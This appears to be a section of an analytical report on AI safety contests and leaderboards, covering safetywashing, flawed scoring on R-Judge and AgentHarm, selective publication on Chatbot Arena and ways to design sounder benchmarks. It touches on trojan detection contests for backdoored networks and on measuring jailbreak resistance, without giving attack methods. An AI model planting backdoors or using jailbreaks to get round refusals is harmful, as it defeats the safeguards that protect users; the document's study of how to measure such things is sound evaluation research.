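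Kaggle's entrants have a reason to be careful because a hidden ranking decides the prizes. Companies that choose which scores to publish don't have that check. On Chatbot Arena, some have privately tested several versions of a model and released only the best result, which is the selection shown in the table above.

This suggests that a safety contest should put little effort into elaborate defences against repeated submission. A large test set, a limit on entries and a second hidden set seem to be enough, as TrojAI's sealed rounds also suggest. Neither these measures nor the Ladder protects a test whose questions are already in a model's training data, a problem that helped to end SWE-bench Verified.

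### Data, ranking or maintainer

ImageNet suggests that the data kept research going. The contest and its yearly meeting ended, but researchers carried on with a server and occasional maintenance. Papers with Code mostly tests the value of a public ranking without the tests behind it. Losing it seems to have been an inconvenience, since people could still read the papers and download the data. The Open LLM Leaderboard is the one case where something stopped at once. When the host withdrew its staff and computers, nobody could add a model, however good the archive was. New entries therefore depended on the maintainer, but the case doesn't show that research on language models slowed.

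All three were large and famous, and other groups were ready to replace what was lost. A small safety leaderboard would probably have no such volunteers, and the end of TrojAI's funding is the closer comparison for a contest organiser.

Whether a benchmark's data stays useful without a maintainer also depends on the type of model being tested. Image classifiers are trained only on photos their makers choose, so ImageNet could go unchanged for years. The same should hold for TrojAI's models, because trojan detectors aren't trained on the open internet. Language models are, so any published list of questions can end up in their training data, including the questions in several of SafeBench's winning benchmarks. Those benchmarks need someone to keep writing new questions or to keep some of them private.

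## Whether the continuing work serves the original question

Even if a maintainer keeps a leaderboard's questions fresh, entrants can climb it without making any AI system safer. They might enter a more capable model, or test many versions and publish only the best. A count of entries would include both as follow-on work.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Larger models do better on most tests, including some meant to measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which ran SafeBench.

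They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They rescaled each test so that the average score was 0 and the variance was 1. Then they found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spread the models out most, which statisticians call the first principal component:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

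Here z₁ to z₁₂ are one model's rescaled scores. The weights w are the same for every model, and their squares add up to 1. This single number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' scores.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, then used Spearman's correlation to measure how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order and −100 per cent the reverse. They flipped safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. They call any correlation below 40 per cent low.

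| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding flattery of the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Supervising models that know more than people | GPQA | 78% |
| | QuALITY | 89% |
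| Avoiding social bias | Three tests | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting altered text | ANLI | 82% |
| Refusing harmful requests under attack | Three attacks on HarmBench | −43% to −28% |
| Resisting altered images | Naturally confusing photos | 98% |
| | Attacks that follow the model's gradients | −42% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −88% to −81% |

(For images, the comparison is with ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.)

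Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety tests mostly track general capability. A contest on one of these would pay for improvements that developers would probably have made anyway by training larger models.

Scores on the benchmarks closest to the safety contests did not rise with capability. One was HarmBench, which grew out of the 2023 trojan contest and tests resistance to attacks. Another tested resistance to gradient-based attacks on images, which is roughly what RobustBench measures, so entrants to that ranking had to work on robustness itself. Some of the researchers had built HarmBench, so they had an interest in this result.

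A strongly negative figure also needs careful interpretation. On WMDP a wrong answer counts as safe, so the least capable models look safest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* similarly notes that people might judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. A developer of large models could hardly use a test like WMDP for safetywashing, but anyone could top the ranking with a tiny model.

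Sometimes the scoring rule decides the matter. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, has two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

For answers given with the same confidence, the Brier score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a), where c is the stated confidence and a is the share of those answers that are right. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always claims to be 70 per cent sure scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but always claims to be 85 per cent sure scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Lower scores are better, so the second model wins easily, although its confidence is ten points off and the first model's is perfect. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation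 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

These figures compare different models, so they aren't evidence against a method that researchers test by changing one model and holding everything else fixed. Used that way, even the Brier score can measure calibration fairly. Ren and colleagues accept this but think such conventions are weak. Early researchers on image corruption used scores that controlled for capability, and later ones gradually moved away from them.

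They left out trojans and other areas that they thought lacked well-established benchmarks. This is odd, since TrojAI's leaderboard had existed for about four years and two of them had organised the Trojan Detection Challenge. But detection contests avoid most of the problem, because all the entrants examine the same trained networks and nobody can win by training a larger one.

### A check on newer models

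Ren and colleagues tested models that are now old. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They are independent researchers who ran each model once per test and describe all their analyses as exploratory.

One of the four, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each is unsafe. The official score is F1:

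F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the records a model calls unsafe that really are unsafe, and R is the share of all unsafe records that it catches. In this dataset 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has R = 1, P = 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. That program would have outranked five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

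How closely R-Judge tracks capability also depends on which score is used. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, had a 71 per cent correlation with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 16 per cent. That correlation had been 85 per cent on the first nine models, which shows how unreliable small samples can be.

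Another test, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main tests. It also wrongly flagged 96 per cent of the harmless records in R-Judge as unsafe, so its lead on AgentHarm may be partly due to incompetence. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm scores had a 72 per cent correlation with scores on a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. That is reassuring, though the two tests should agree because both measure willingness to help with harm.

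Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability in 21 models (8 per cent) and a modest one in a larger group of 41 (34 per cent). The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations using other attacks and older models. Jailbreak resistance still seems to be partly separate from capability, but a funder can't assume that the relationship will hold for the next generation of models. The relationship with capability also changed in later models for several of the Inverse Scaling Prize's winning tasks.

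A high score may not reflect the model's own behavior. *AIR-BENCH Live (2026)*, an updated test of whether models refuse harmful requests, gives a perfect 1.00 to two of the 14 models it covers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Filters run by their developers had blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The best score without this effect was 0.89. The two perfect scores are therefore no evidence about how to train a safer model, though the filters may well protect the public.

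### What went wrong on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues include among their tests of alignment, turns the public's votes between two anonymous answers into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. It also found no private tests by academic laboratories.

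To measure the advantage of testing several versions of a model, the researchers entered two identical copies of one without telling the leaderboard's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in another they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

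They also found that companies had unequal access to the public's questions. Models from Google and OpenAI together received about 40 per cent of the data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture in which 70 per cent of the data came from the Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it gained little on other tasks. This suggests that a company can climb the ranking by learning the habits of the Arena's users.

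LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that they had helped Cohere, where many of the critics worked, test nine unreleased models in 2025. They said the simulated gain depended on a spread that the critics had chosen arbitrarily. They put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. They also pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there is not a gain on the Arena.

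Some of the dispute is about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and gave 40.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues' paper lists 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for open-weight models (which people can download), a total of 38.6 per cent.

The critics' own experiment suggests a gain closer to LMArena's figure than to 100 points. Their two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11. The best of ten identical copies would then look about 16 points too good, and the best of 27 about 21 points too good. Real differences between versions would add to this, but part of the gain would then come from finding a better model, as LMArena argues. Still, nobody disputes that companies could choose which version to publish, and a model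 gets much of its publicity when its first score appears. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived.

A small safety leaderboard would share some of these faults. Chance matters more when people do the judging and votes are few. In the earlier BASALT example, 100 judgments gave a standard error of 5 points, so the best of ten equally good agents would look nearly 8 points better than it was. RobustBench's entrants score their own entries, so nobody else can know how many versions they tried, although the test is large enough to limit the effect of luck. Any leaderboard that relies on a company's online service can also lose models when the company withdraws them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the Arena's 243 models had effectively dropped out of the voting, while the operators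 officially listed 47 as dropped.

Safety tests face less commercial pressure than Chatbot Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were using Arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. Few companies would make 27 versions of a model to win at trojan detection. That could change for any safety test that governments start to use when deciding whether a company may release a model.

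### Crowding onto the part that can be scored

Even a fair leaderboard with a good metric may distort a field. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks helped narrow machine learning to one approach, building ever larger neural networks. They used interviews, archives and estimates of how many papers appeared on each family of methods between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, the year after a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Work on the other families stayed roughly flat, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank.

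They offer several reasons. If researchers need a record score to publish in a leading venue, the safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly. Larger networks and more data reliably raised scores, and technology companies had the money for both. Reviewers and funders then put less weight on qualities that scores don't measure, such as how much data a method needs and whether anyone can explain how it works.

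The period from the late 1980s to 2011 is evidence against blaming benchmarks alone for the narrowing of research, because researchers used them heavily and several families of methods still flourished. Journals still asked for theory and evidence of efficiency, and no single method could raise its score just by using more computing power. Research narrowed when both conditions changed. Cheap graphics processors and large datasets arrived at about the same time, and their effect can't be separated from that of benchmarks using the publication counts.

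A funder who wants to move effort to a neglected problem risks having newcomers settle on the part of it that is scored. In an invented example, ten researchers work on a question, two on a part that a program can score and eight on the rest. A contest brings in ten more people, all for the scorable part, and four of the original eight join them. The total doubles to 20, and a count of papers would look excellent, but the number of people working on the rest of the question falls from eight to four.

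AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, effectively solved the prediction task in the CASP contest, but Koch and Peterson write that biologists are no closer to understanding how proteins fold. For drug designers the prediction may be enough. In AI safety, the part a contest leaves unscored is often the reason for holding it. Mallen and colleagues could score their probes only because they knew the right answers, whereas the original puzzle about latent knowledge concerns answers that people can't check. Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones is a sensible substitute, but researchers could spend years improving their scores without learning whether the results carry over to questions whose answers people can't check.

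### The defence of comparable scores

Koch and Peterson also supply some of the best evidence for the other side, a case in which two rounds of scoring settled which approach to speech recognition was better after years of argument had failed to. In 1987 DARPA held its first speech-recognition contest of this kind, between a system built on hand-written rules and a statistical one that many linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won decisively.

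The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson makes a similar case in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning (2023)*. Many researchers looked down on deep learning, he recalls, until striking results on a benchmark they all understood began to change their minds. Moritz Hardt, who helped devise the Ladder rule for leaderboards, concedes more to the critics. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he accepts that benchmarks perpetuate biases and give large companies an advantage. He writes that statisticians would have locked the test data away, while machine-learning researchers put it online for everyone, so by the statisticians' reasoning benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

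The speech contests exposed a weak approach and persuaded people to abandon it, so the defenders and critics of contests are partly describing the same event. Safety research has a small example of such exposure in the four published defences that failed almost completely on RobustBench. Abandoning an approach is a serious loss only if it would have done better later, as neural networks did after decades out of favour.

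### When judges' taste decides

Before DARPA turned to scored contests, it chose AI projects much as an idea contest chooses essays, but with less written material to judge. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, its managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work. The researchers had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another, so the managers relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Edward Feigenbaum, a researcher DARPA funded, recalled that students of a few eminent people were "in".

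The judges of the safety essay contests were better informed, and many of the entries were public. But they also had no outside check on their decisions, and the Worldviews Contest judges said that another panel might have chosen differently. A later result can still show that an essay was wrong, for example if someone finds an error in a proof or a forecast fails. The contests have no procedure for taking that result into account, however, so the winner keeps the prize and the next entrants learn only what the judges liked. On a leaderboard, a stronger attack can lower an old entry's rank, as apparently happened to MeanSparse on RobustBench.

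Koch and Peterson describe how most sciences judge work without a scoreboard. Many researchers weigh a claim against several standards at once, and over years they either use it or ignore it. An idea contest also applies several standards, but only a few people judge the work, and they do it in a few weeks.

*Position (2026)* argues that machine-learning research should centre on ideas, each supported by experiments designed for it. It also warns that benchmark results can be fragile, because the choice of test set may affect which method wins more than the methods themselves do. Scored contests therefore also depend on taste, since the organisers choose the test. But they make that choice once and in public, and others can criticise it and build a different test.

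### What a safety leaderboard would need

A better score counts as progress on the original question only if it is hard to get without making that progress. The simplest way to keep capability gains from raising scores is to give all entrants the same models and let them change only the safety method, as the trojan contests did. An entry rule requiring this should hold better than a convention, which later researchers can drop.

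Where entrants bring their own models, the organisers should publish the correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and recalculate it as new models arrive. SafeBench's judges used their own opinion to decide how clearly an entry measured safety, and a funder could ask for this correlation as well. If two rankings are unrelated, the correlation between them still varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models, so it takes about 25 models to tell 40 per cent from zero with the usual confidence. With seven, chance often produces large correlations. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −64 per cent on seven models, but the correlation was 2 per cent on 18.

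Before launch, the organisers should score some worthless entries, such as a program that always answers "unsafe" and a model too weak to do anything harmful. If either does well, they need a different scoring method. They should also state whether a score is for a model alone or for a service with filters around it.

Singh and colleagues' remedies for the Arena suit a small leaderboard and need few resources. Operators should publish every score, including those of private versions, and never let an entrant withdraw one. They should also limit how many versions an entrant can test at once (Singh and colleagues suggest three) and list the models they remove.

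Keeping questions secret is harder to arrange, because outsiders then have to trust the operator. *Position* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes a design that eases this problem, as an addition to open benchmarks. The operator runs the entries on sealed questions, regularly replaces some of them, and later publishes the old ones so that anyone can check them.

None of this shows whether the scored task still represents the original question. To check, the organisers need a second test that doesn't count towards the ranking. If leaderboard scores rise and results on the second test don't, the entrants are getting better only at the leaderboard. TrojAI's evaluators had such a test when they ran detectors on models from other rounds. A funder could pay for one every year or two and set aside some prize money for work on the unscored part of the question.
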